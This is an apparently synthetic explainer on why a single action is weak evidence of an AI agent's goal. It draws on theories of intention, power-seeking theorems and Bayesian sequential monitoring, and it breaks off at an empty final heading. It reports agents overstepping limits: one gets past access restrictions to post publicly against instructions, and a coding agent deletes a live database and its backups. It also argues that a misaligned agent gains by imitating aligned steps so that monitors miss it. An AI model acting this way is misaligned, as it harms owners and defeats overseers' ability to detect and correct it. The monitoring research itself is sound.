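# Why single actions rarely reveal whether an agent is pursuing the intended goal

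## Actions, goals and intentions

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in steps. It opens files, runs programs and sends messages, and it looks at the result of each step before choosing the next. The people who deploy agents often monitor them, either by reading the logs or by having another program read them. They can see what the agent did more easily than whether it was pursuing the goal its owners intended. A single action is usually poor evidence of an agent's goal, because agents with quite different goals need to take many of the same steps. Employers looking for thieves among their staff have long had the same difficulty, and philosophers were writing about a version of it in the 1950s.

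Suppose a company's nightly backup of its customer database has failed for three nights, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The agent reads a file of credentials, the passwords and access keys that let programs log in to one another. It manually copies the database to a different storage location than the usual one. Then it changes a permission so that another account can read and write there.

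A competent engineer might have done the same. An expired key can stop a backup, so the credentials file is a sensible place to look. Copying the database by hand shows whether the fault is in the copying or in the nightly schedule, and the backup job needs permission to use the new location. But someone who wanted to steal the database would also need a key, a copy, and an account that can reach the copy.

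An *action* is one step that an observer can record, such as opening the credentials file or changing the permission. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of an agent's actions over one task, together with what the agent observed along the way, such as the error message that led it to the credentials file. A *policy* is the rule that determines what the agent would do in every situation it could meet. Many of those situations never arise, so nobody sees the whole policy, and a trajectory shows only the part the agent followed during one task.

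A *goal* is an outcome that an agent chooses its actions to bring about. The *intended goal* is the outcome that the people who deployed the agent want, including limits on how the agent achieves it. For example, the company wants a working backup without customer records ending up on a stranger's server. A *misaligned agent* pursues some other goal. An agent that pursues the intended goal but makes a mistake, even a serious one, is not misaligned. An *instrumental action* is one that an agent takes to help achieve a further goal. All of the backup agent's steps are instrumental whether it is making a backup or stealing data, since neither an engineer nor a thief wants to change a permission for its own sake.

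### Harm, broken instructions and purpose

Someone watching the backup agent may want to know whether it did harm, whether it broke an instruction, or what goal it was pursuing. These questions are easy to confuse, and a few variations on the story show how they differ.

| What the agent does | Harm? | Explicit instruction broken? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the database to a company server and gets the backup running | No | No | Repair |
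| Confuses source and destination, and writes an old copy over the live database | Yes | No | Repair |
| Changes a permission that the engineer told it to leave alone; the backup then works | None so far | Yes | Repair |
| Copies the database to a company server so as to pass it to a buyer later; the session ends first | None so far | No | Theft |

The successful repair and the unfinished theft can involve exactly the same actions up to the moment the session ends. A monitor that looks for harm correctly passes both, because neither has caused any. Detecting harm and detecting a wrong goal are different tasks, and doing well at one doesn't show that a monitor can do the other. Preparation can also come long before the act it serves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates taking preparatory steps towards something from beginning to do it, as when a person buys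 flour and eggs with the intention of baking and turns on the oven a week later. The person already intends to bake while in the shop, but the shopkeeper can't tell that from the purchase.

An agent can also break an instruction out of attachment to the task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that works on its own for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions ask for results as a GitHub pull request, which is a public proposal to change the shared code. The model followed the contest's instructions and got past restrictions on outside access to do so.

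Nothing in the account suggests that the model had an aim beyond finishing the job as the contest laid it out. But the intended goal included the limit, so whether the model was misaligned depends on why it didn't follow the Slack instruction. If it had forgotten the instruction, it made a mistake. If it remembered the instruction and disregarded it, it was pursuing the task without the limit, which is a different but closely related goal. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so forgetting could explain the choice of GitHub. It explains less well why the model spent an hour looking for a way past the access restrictions.

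The word "misalignment" does little to help sort such cases, because writers use it for different things. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 working sessions between software developers and coding agents, applies it to any observable breakdown that needs correction or repair. It separates failures to carry out what the developer explicitly asked from failures to grasp what the developer meant, so "intention" refers to the developer's intention. The analysis counts a case only when the developer visibly corrects the agent or pushes back, and it leaves out work that the agent took on unasked. This is reasonable for measuring how well agents serve their users, but it does not distinguish honest misunderstandings from wrong goals.

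Yet a mistake and a misaligned act may look the same. PocketOS, whose software handles bookings and payments for rental businesses, lost its live data in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, as reported in eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, a coding agent encountered a credential mismatch in staging, the test version of the system. Without asking Crane what to do, it found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the live database and its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task, which is probably right, since neither account points to any other goal. But an agent that wanted to ruin PocketOS could have left the same log entries.

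Identical actions can differ in what the system knew. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long statement of Google DeepMind's approach, uses this difference to separate misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from a mistake, in which it causes harm without knowing. The paper explains "knowing" in terms of the reasons for a harmful output. Intrinsic reasons are factors that the system could in principle predict, so they must be present in the system or its training. Extrinsic reasons lie in the surroundings. For example, a system might tell a joke about death that would normally be funny to a user who is at a funeral. The joke is a mistake because nobody told the system about the funeral.

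This is a very wide notion of knowledge. It covers factors that the system could not put into words but researchers could read off its internal activity. It also makes a loan-scoring program with a built-in bias against minority applicants misaligned, although such a program hardly pursues a goal. The class Shah and colleagues describe therefore includes more than agents with a wrong goal. Their distinction still gives clear guidance for the deleted database. The deletion command is identical either way, so researchers would need to check whether anything in the agent registered that the data were live and that the owner would object.

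### What it is to intend an outcome

When we ask what an action was for, we are asking about intention, a word that also has several uses. I can intend to finish a letter by Friday, type a word intentionally, and type it with the intention of finishing the letter. Monitoring for a wrong goal is mostly about the last use, the intention *with which* an agent acts.

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man moving his arm up and down to work a pump. In doing so he pumps water, fills a house's supply and, because the water contains poison, poisons the people who live there. These are all descriptions of one action, and each later description gives an intention with which he does what the earlier ones describe. The backup agent's copying fits into a similar series, in which the agent runs a command, copies a database, tests the new storage and repairs the backup. It fits equally well into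 another, in which the agent runs a command, copies a database and acquires customer records to sell. Both series begin with the same two descriptions, so an observer who records only the copying cannot tell which intention the agent has.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for this kind of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if it would have no reason to prefer that action to some alternative once the alternative was guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

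In their first case, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the insurance pays 50,000, the garage is worth 20,000 to Bob, and he does not care about the car. Setting the fire leaves him 30,000 better off, while leaving the garage alone gains him nothing.

If Bob were guaranteed the insurance money whether or not he lit the match, leaving the garage alone would be worth 50,000, more than the fire, and he would no longer want to start one. So he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were instead certain to be wrecked whether or not he lit the match, leaving the garage alone would still be worth zero and the fire 30,000, and he would still start it. So he did not intend to destroy the car, though he foresaw that the fire would do so.

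The formal version compares policies. Let $\pi$ be the policy the agent follows, $\hat{\pi}$ one it could have followed instead, $U$ its utility (a number for how good things turn out by its own lights), and $Y$ a set of outcomes. Leaving aside a refinement for chance, the central condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

The left side is what the agent expects from the policy it follows. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in $Y$ came out as they do under $\pi$. Bob's figures satisfy the condition when $Y$ is the payment (30,000 ≤ 50,000) but not when $Y$ is the car (30,000 ≤ 0). Ward and colleagues also require that no smaller set of outcomes satisfy the condition. Without this requirement, the payment and the wrecked car would satisfy it as a pair because of the payment alone, and the car would count as intended.

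The refinement for chance excludes lucky results from what an agent intends. A recommendation program that maximises viewing time intends a user to watch the addictive videos it shows. If the user falls asleep with the app running, viewing time also rises, but the program does not intend that increase because its choices did not affect it.

The test also counts means as intended. Ward and colleagues describe a coffee-fetching robot that acquires beans, operates the espresso machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off. The robot intends each of these steps, because it could skip any that were sure to happen anyway. The backup agent likewise intends to copy the database, but a thief would too, so only the outcomes later in the series distinguish the two.

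What an agent intends also depends on what it believes. In an old philosophical example that the paper discusses, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know who it was. An agent that deletes live data because it believes the data is a test copy is in a similar position, except that it had no prior plan to cause harm.

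Definitions of intent differ on cases like Bob's. Ward and colleagues define what lawyers call direct intent, where the agent wants the outcome either for itself or as a means. They acknowledge that a wider notion, indirect intent, also covers near-certain side effects. Under that notion, a man who blows up an aeroplane for the insurance on it murders the passengers even if their deaths are of no use to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which a worker is paid to pump water into a house and carries on after learning that the water contains poison. On the account given there, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. Likewise, an agent that repaired the backup by a method it knew would wipe a colleague's files would not intend the loss in Ward and colleagues' sense, but it would be misaligned in Shah and colleagues'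 sense. It would also be pursuing a goal other than the intended one if the company's goal included leaving other people's files alone. Whether the agent knew the files would be lost probably matters more to the colleague than whether it intended the loss.

### What the agent would have done otherwise

On the night of the fire, the insurance money was not coming to Bob anyway. Whether he intended to collect it depends on what he would have done if it had been coming, and no recording of the fire, however clear, could show that. Anscombe reached a related conclusion by a different argument, that calling an action intentional does not refer to an extra feature attached to it at the time.

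The same comparison separates the two backup agents. If a colleague fixes the nightly job by other means at noon, an agent whose goal was a working backup no longer needs its copy of the database, but an agent whose goal was to get the customer records still does. If nobody fixes the job, the log shows only that the agent made the copy. It can't distinguish the two intentions because an intention is a property of the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in other circumstances, and the log records only one course of events.

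One remedy is to change the agent's circumstances deliberately and watch what it does. Ward and colleagues use this idea to define a purely behavioural kind of intention, in which an agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is fixed in advance. They prove that this definition agrees with the one based on beliefs and utility if the agent acts optimally under every such change in circumstances and departs from the alternative policy only when it strictly gains by doing so.

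In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they put the coin directly in front of that agent, it kept running to the end of the level. So it had not been pursuing the coin, or at least the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for its actions. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, did change course for a coin in front of it. When the coin is at the far right, both agents run right and finish at the coin, so even an unlimited record of play on such levels could fit either goal, reaching the coin or reaching the end of the level.

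Experiments like this can mislead, because changing one circumstance can also change the agent's beliefs or priorities. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, to translate a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user had the knowledge. A better explanation is that the extra sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was, or may have led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful.

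Someone reviewing a finished trajectory cannot even experiment. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, give an example. An agent writing code inside an AI company uses a library function that accepts SQL, the standard language for database commands. Such input needs sanitising, which means neutralising anything that an outsider could use to slip in their own commands. The function doesn't do this, but its documentation leaves that unclear. The agent passes in unsanitised SQL, and the code goes into the company's live system with a security hole.

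If the agent had written in its notes that the missing check was a great opportunity to escape, its intent would be clear. But another agent could take the same actions without writing anything like that. It may have wanted the hole there, or it may have assumed that the function did the cleaning, as programmers sometimes do. Its actions alone don't show which. The researchers conclude that intentional misalignment is a relation between a trajectory and the agent that produced it, rather than a property of the trajectory itself, and that the same code can be sabotage from one agent and an oversight from another.

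### Three kinds of monitoring

Monitors differ in how much of this they consider. *Action-level monitoring* judges each action with little or no context. OpenAI sums up its question as "is this action allowed?", which for the backup agent means checking whether it may open this file or change that permission. *Trajectory-level monitoring* judges an action, or the whole run, in light of everything that came before. The question becomes "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?", and such a monitor could notice that the agent granted access to an account that has no part in the nightly backup. *Intent inference* directly estimates what the agent is trying to achieve, using its behaviour, its chain of thought (the reasoning text a language model writes before it acts or answers), or its internal states (the patterns of numerical activity inside the model).

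## Why different goals call for the same actions

The backup agent's steps could have served either a repair or a theft, but anyone can invent two stories that overlap, so the example proves little by itself. The argument that such overlap is normal has four premises:

1. Agents reach their goals through means.
2. Many means serve many goals.
3. Most steps of a long task are means of this kind.
4. An agent that wishes to seem aligned has reason to prefer such steps.

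If this is true, most single actions have *instrumental ambiguity*, meaning they would serve both the intended goal and some other goal, so someone who sees one of them learns little about which goal the agent has. The ambiguity would exist even if the agent were hiding nothing, since a thief who had never heard of monitoring would still need the key to the database. An agent's wish to seem aligned makes the ambiguity worse.

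Agents act as a means to their goals, but they can also care about an act for its own sake. Gallow allows for this in *Instrumental Divergence*, which uses decision theory to test claims about the means that intelligent agents share. An agent that wants above all to calculate the digits of pi may not want to take time off for anything else, however useful. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an agent averse to seeking power, which would pass up chances that its other goals recommend. Acts that an agent likes or dislikes for their own sake can reveal a good deal about it. But routine work consists largely of steps like opening a credentials file, and it is hard to see why an agent would have a preference either way about those.

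### Means that many goals share

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals intact, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless something specifically counteracted this. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Bostrom wrote that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals because achieving them would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations".

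Bostrom infers what an agent will do from what would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims, because agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if it were easy to get away with, since other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Gallow also separates the claims, noting that a billion dollars would be useful but not worth the time it would take to get. An action that would help with either of two goals is therefore ambiguous to an observer in practice only if agents with either goal would be likely to take it.

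### One outcome or nine

Suppose an agent can reach ten possible outcomes, A to J. It can go straight to A and stop there, or go to a hub from which it can reach any of the other nine. The value it gives each outcome is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and it heads for the outcome it values most. Each outcome is equally likely to be that one, so the agent has a nine in ten chance of going to the hub, and seeing it go there rules out only A as its goal.

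An observer who sees it go there can rule out A. We can measure what the observer has learned in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers:

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{P(\text{hub})} = \log_2 \frac{10}{9} \approx 0.15$$

Identifying one goal out of ten takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits, and the trip to the hub provides only 0.15 bits, less than a twentieth of that. The observer gets the other 3.17 bits when the agent leaves the hub for a particular outcome. If the intended goal is B and the feared goal is C, the trip doesn't help the observer tell which of them the agent has, because it is evidence only against A.

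Gallow discusses a similar case. Each day an agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With ten prizes the calculation is the same, because the agent waits on the first day unless the first prize is its favourite.

An observer learns more from seeing an agent use a means when the agent gives up something to use it. In this example, the agent gives up nothing by going through the hub. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and going through the hub now subtracts 0.2 from the value the agent receives. The share of agents that choose the hub falls from 90% to 70%, and seeing that choice gives the observer 0.51 bits. If the hub subtracts 0.5, only 40% choose it and the observer gets 1.32 bits.

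The starting assumptions about the agent's goals matter just as much. If the designers had trained the agent to prefer A, and such training worked nine times in ten, the trip to the hub would be a rare event carrying 3.32 bits of information, and it would be strong evidence that the training had failed.

### From the hub to a theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result of this type without relying on random draws. The paper describes an environment as a set of states and the actions that move an agent between them. A reward function expresses a goal mathematically by giving each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as the environment allows.

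The paper works out what holds for "most" goals by shuffling a reward function's values among the states in every possible way. In the hub example, if the ten outcomes have ten different values, exactly nine-tenths of the shuffles put the highest value beyond the hub, whatever the values are. The theorem covers more complicated environments. Suppose the places where an agent could settle after taking one road include a relabelled copy of the places it could reach by a second. Then at least as many shuffles favour the first road as the second. If the first road also leads to an extra destination that would be the best one under some reward function, then for some reward functions strictly more shuffles favour the first road. The theorem gives the direction of the tendency but not its strength, so the nine-tenths figure comes only from counting the outcomes in the hub example.

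When a ghost is to the player's left in Pac-Man, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of possible endings within reach. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favor dodging the ghost, although few of them resemble the game's actual score. Someone who watches the player dodge learns almost nothing about whether it wants points. Turner and colleagues also conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many environments where it is possible, so seeing an agent with an optimal policy avoid shutdown would reveal little about its goal.

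The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe all of it.
- The agent follows an optimal policy and maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so the cost of getting anywhere drops out.
- The environment has the required symmetry, which irregular chance events can spoil.
- Every shuffle counts equally, even though people who write reward functions try to choose good ones.

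The theorem also describes where agents end up, not the steps they take to get there. Turner and colleagues define power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from a given state on average across many goals, and they describe an environment in which seeking it is a detour for most reward functions. An observer of single steps can therefore safely apply the theorem only when an action commits the agent to one set of destinations or another.

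*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the assumption of optimal behaviour and considers agents that choose at random or learn as they go. Turner has nevertheless come to criticise how people use the original result. In a 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post about that result, Turner calls the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. An agent trained on a reward may not have that reward as its goal. This is a serious objection to using the theorem to predict what trained systems will do. It applies less to the hub example, which only requires an agent that ranks outcomes in some way.

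### How much converges

Gallow's main result counts against Bostrom's list. It concerns an agent making a one-off choice between two acts when we know nothing about its desires. We have no reason to expect it to want any one outcome more than another, and learning how much it wants one outcome doesn't help us predict how much it wants the others. Under these assumptions, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer the first act as the second, even if one of them gains it resources or saves its life. An agent whose only aim is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology, because doing so would only delay the milk.

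Gallow finds that agents with random desires still lean towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping the desires they have, and towards choices that leave more choices open later. Even the last tendency, the one in the hub example, differs from a drive to survive. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent that picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play, since most of the available plans begin with playing.

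If goals converge less than Bostrom thought, single choices are more informative about goals in general, a consequence Gallow doesn't discuss. A choice that splits the possible goals evenly yields a full bit of information, more than six times what the hub yields. But from that bit the observer learns only which of two sets of consequences the agent prefers, and the intended goal and the feared one may favour the same set.

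Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis on weaker assumptions, which don't require the values of different outcomes to be independent. If one position offers every prospect that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival and free information usually add prospects in this way. But most real options each close off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover every such pair and still predict which option an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

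The proof uses two options that suit different goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option is a fair lottery from which the agent may remove any one outcome. The second is a lottery in which the agent may make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the first option, because removing that outcome makes it certain to be content, while the second option gives it a chance of only 11/12. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives that outcome a chance of 3/12 instead of 1/9. Since neither option is better for every goal, an observer who sees the choice learns something about the agent.

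Other recent replies are more guarded. *The Veto Variable* (2026) avoids assumptions about how likely different goals are by treating the human power to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal. It concedes Gallow's point that knowing the direction of an incentive, but not its strength, is not enough to predict what an agent will do. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require agents to keep their desires, a tendency Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo-3 at different stages of training, treats convergence as a conditional thesis. It concludes that the critics have changed what researchers must show by experiment but have not eliminated the safety concern.

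Most of this debate is about whether advanced AI would seize power from humanity, and on that question the critics have a strong case. Thorstad points out that even if many agents pursue some power, they wouldn't necessarily pursue it to the point of catastrophe. But for a single action to be ambiguous, the two goals an observer is trying to tell apart only need to share a means on the task at hand, one easy enough for both agents to use. In Thorstad's comparison, most people want a monthly salary but very few rob banks. We therefore learn little about what someone wants from seeing them go to work, but a great deal from seeing them rob a bank. Reading a file or requesting access to a server is much more like going to work.

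AI agents also sometimes acquire resources before they have a specific use for them. In August 2026, researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated more than 1,200 agents to which OpenAI had given tasks that turned out to be impossible to solve legitimately. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, often reasoning that it was a generic capability that might help the group. Someone who saw only that step would have struggled to tell what it was for, because by Cotra's account the agents often had no specific plan for it.

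### Long tasks and the wish to seem aligned

None of these results comes from counting the steps of real tasks, so the premise that most steps of a long task serve many different goals rests on what we know about ordinary work. An agent that repairs software has to log in, search for files, read them, run commands and deal with errors, and so does an agent that sabotages it. In the backup story, the step that would most clearly distinguish the thief, handing the copy to a buyer, comes last. A short task, such as fetching milk, has fewer shared steps before the one that reveals the goal.

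But long tasks also contain steps that fit one goal much better than another. If the backup agent corrects an error in the nightly schedule, that is a step a repairer needs and a thief does not. The number of ambiguous steps therefore depends on which other goal the observer has in mind. If the observer suspects the agent of using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, much of the repair work is evidence against that suspicion. The premise that different goals call for the same actions is strongest for misaligned agents that also do their job. For example, if the agent means to repair the backup *and* keep a copy of the records, every step of the repair fits both that goal and the intended one, including correcting the schedule.

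Some agents may have a reason to do the job well so as to seem aligned. Thorstad, although sceptical of the larger argument about power, accepts that agents with misaligned goals may have incentives to deceive us about them. This follows from the same reasoning about means and ends, because if people would stop an agent once they recognised its goal, hiding the goal helps the agent achieve it. When several steps would serve the goal about equally well, the agent does better to take one that an aligned agent would also take, so an observer is least likely to see the steps that would reveal the most.

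The incentive to imitate an aligned agent applies only to agents that can tell their own goal from the intended one, expect people to react to the difference, and care enough about later results to wait. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level showed no sign of meeting any of these conditions. Where the incentive does apply, it makes aligned-looking actions weaker evidence of an aligned goal. But an agent that imitated an aligned agent in every situation would bring about only the intended outcome, so unless that outcome also satisfies its own goal, it has to depart from the intended behaviour somewhere to get what it wants.

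### Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde

The examples so far have described actions in phrases like "goes to the hub" or "reads the file". A dispute among philosophers and psychologists about human movement shows how much depends on the way an action is described. It began with the discovery in monkeys of mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when the animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Some researchers proposed that we understand other people's intentions by replaying their movements in our own minds. Jacob and Jeannerod replied in *The motor theory of social cognition* (2005) that such replaying is neither sufficient nor necessary for reading another person's mind.

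A well-known example borrows Robert Louis Stevenson's characters. Dr Jekyll is a surgeon who removes the appendixes of anaesthetised patients. Mr Hyde, who is the same man, makes the same hand movements on victims who are awake, because he enjoys their pain. An observer who mentally replayed the grasping of the scalpel would get the same result both times.

Jacob (2008), in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?*, distinguishes motor intentions from prior intentions. A motor intention guides a movement, such as pressing a switch down with the right index finger. A prior intention is what the person wants to achieve by that movement. The same press can serve an intention to turn a light on or off, depending on whether the light is already on. At a party, Jill can point at her watch to tell Bill that she wants to leave or that the watch is wrong. Because one motor intention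 can serve many prior intentions, identifying the motor intention does not settle which prior intention a person has.

Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2015), in *Intentions in the brain*, reject the assumption that Jekyll and Hyde would move in exactly the same way. They review experiments that keep the object and surroundings constant and change only what the person means to do next. In one, participants grasped a bottle to pour from it, move it, throw it or pass it to someone, and they extended their middle and ring fingers more when they were going to pour. In another, people placed their thumb and index finger higher on a bottle when they meant to pour from it than when they meant only to lift it. People also opened their fingers less widely, and closed them faster, when they meant to move an object than when they meant to hand it to a partner.

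Observers may not be able to see a difference that instruments can measure, so other experiments tested them with video. Sartori and colleagues recorded people reaching for an object to cooperate with a partner, to compete with an opponent, or to act alone at a natural or a fast speed. They analysed the movements and chose representative clips of each intention. Viewers could tell cooperative, competitive and individual movements apart without seeing the context, and they did about as well when they could see only the arm and forearm. Manera and colleagues showed only three points of light, on the wrist, the thumb and the index finger, and viewers could still tell social movements from individual ones.

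Naish and colleagues showed viewers a hand reaching for something either to eat it or to put it somewhere, and adjusted the length of the clip after each answer. In contrast to the positive findings, viewers could identify the goal only after seeing part of what happened after the grasp. Ansuini and colleagues object that nobody had checked whether the earlier movements in these clips actually differed. That is fair, but the same point limits the positive findings. Sartori and colleagues had chosen their clips for being representative, so their result shows that people can use the differences when they are present, but does not show how often ordinary movements contain them.

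Some of the differences may also come from the physical task rather than the intention. In one experiment, people placed an egg-shaped object either in a hollow base or in a partner's open hand, and their movements to the hand were slower and more curved. Jacob pointed out that the complexity of an object's landing place is known to affect how people move it. *Perceiving what you intend to do from what you do* (Quesque and Coello, 2015) describes an experiment that removes this difference. Participants moved a wooden peg from a nearby spot to the middle of a table, knowing in advance whether they or a partner would move it next. The peg, the path and the landing place were the same in both conditions. When the partner was to move next, participants took longer to start, moved more slowly and lifted the peg higher.

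This shows that an intention towards another person can alter a movement even when the physical task stays the same, but it does not show that we could tell Hyde from Jekyll. Quesque and Coello suggest that people unintentionally exaggerate these movements to catch a partner's attention and make cooperation easier, and Hyde has no reason to help his victim in that way. In the bottle experiments, the intentions led to different next movements, and a hand about to pour needs a different grip from one about to throw, whereas Jekyll and Hyde are about to make the same cut. Ansuini and colleagues propose that Dr Watson could tell the two apart by watching the hand reach for the scalpel, even in an operating theatre, but they offer this as a hypothesis, and none of the experiments they describe tests anything like it.

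The experiments do establish that ambiguity depends partly on how finely someone describes an act. "He picked up the bottle" fits pouring and throwing equally well, while a record of the angle of each finger may not. Suppose the hub has two doors, and agents use the one nearer to their destination. The left door is nearer to four of the nine outcomes, and the right door is nearer to the other five. An observer who records only "went to the hub" still gets 0.15 bits. One who also records the door gets 1.32 bits from the left door or 1 bit from the right, even though the agent's behavior is the same.

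A more detailed description of an action helps reveal an agent's goal only if agents with different goals differ in that detail and the observer knows how. If the intended outcome and the feared one both lie behind the left door, recording which door the agent chose does not help distinguish them. A log entry that gives the exact command, the files it covered and the address the copy went to is better evidence than the words "copied a database", because repairers and thieves may differ in how much they copy and where they send it. But two agents with different goals can issue exactly the same command. Examining that action more closely will not tell them apart, so the observer has to look at what else the agent did.

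## How evidence about a goal builds up from step to step

An observer who looks at several actions needs a way to combine them, and Bayes' rule provides one. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 10%, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Call a run honest if the agent pursues the intended goal. Write $M$ for a misaligned run, $H$ for an honest one and $a$ for an action that the observer sees. Then

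$$\frac{P(M\mid a)}{P(H\mid a)} \;=\; \frac{P(M)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(a\mid M)}{P(a\mid H)}$$

The left side is the odds that the run is misaligned after the observer has seen the action. The odds beforehand, $P(M)/P(H)$, come from the *base rate*, the share of all runs that are misaligned. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the action in a misaligned run divided by its probability in an honest one. A ratio above 1 makes misalignment more probable, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

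Suppose that one run in 10,000 is misaligned, so the odds of misalignment start at 1 to 9,999, and that agents open a sensitive file, such as the backup agent's credentials file, at 30% of steps in misaligned runs and 10% of steps in honest ones. If an observer looks at one step and sees the agent open such a file, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.1 = 3. The odds become 3 to 9,999, and the probability of misalignment rises from 1 in 10,000 to only about 3 in 10,000. If the observer looked at the same step in 10,000 runs, about 1,000 honest agents would be opening a sensitive file.

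Steps where the agent does something else also count as evidence. They make up 70% of steps in misaligned runs and 90% in honest ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of about 0.78. Between four and five of them cancel out one read.

### Watching until the evidence is strong enough

If the chance of a read at one step in each kind of run does not depend on what happened at the other steps, the observer can multiply the ratios together. To be 90% sure that a run is misaligned, the observer needs odds of 9 to 1. Reaching those odds from 1 to 9,999 takes a combined ratio of about 90,000. Eleven reads in a row would be enough, since $3^{11}$ is about 177,000, but such a streak is unlikely because a misaligned agent in this example opens a sensitive file at fewer than a third of its steps.

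To find out how long the observer should expect to wait, it helps to take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. With natural logarithms the unit of evidence is the nat, about 1.44 bits. In a misaligned run, the average step contributes

$$0.3 \ln 3 + 0.7 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.9} \approx 0.154 \text{ nats}$$

The target is $\ln 90{,}000 \approx 11.4$ nats, so the observer needs roughly $11.4/0.154 \approx 74$ steps. In an honest run, the average step contributes −0.116 nats, so the total drifts downwards.

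Abraham Wald turned this kind of running total into a formal procedure, the sequential probability ratio test, described in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). The observer sets an upper and a lower limit in advance and updates the combined ratio after every observation. The observer stops and judges the run misaligned if the ratio reaches the upper limit, or honest if it falls to the lower limit, and otherwise waits for another step. *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Lauritzen, 2004) works through the test for independent yes-or-no observations, like the reads here. In that case, only the number of reads and the number of other steps matter, not their order.

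With an upper limit of 90,000 and a lower limit of 1/100, an honest run needs about 40 steps on average before the observer can clear it, and the observer wrongly clears at most about one misaligned run in 100. Wald also showed that an honest run has at most a 1 in 90,000 chance of reaching the upper limit, however long the observer watches. Among 10,000 runs, the observer should therefore expect to accuse at most 0.11 honest ones for each misaligned one, which gives the 90% figure.

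In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low as these needs fewer observations on average, whether the run is honest or misaligned. A test with a length fixed in advance would need about 160 steps to match the error rates in this example. The waiting time averages 74 steps, but its standard deviation is about 35. Some misaligned runs would reach the limit after 40 steps, and others would finish their task before reaching it.

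Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered his patients. The death of one elderly patient is very weak evidence against a doctor, because the patients of honest doctors die too. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential probability ratio test*, Spiegelhalter and colleagues showed that the test could have helped to identify Shipman as a murderer well before the authorities did. But a count of deaths doesn't show intent, because a doctor who was incompetent or had unusually frail patients could produce the same count. Someone would still have to find out why the patients died.

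### When one explanation covers every read

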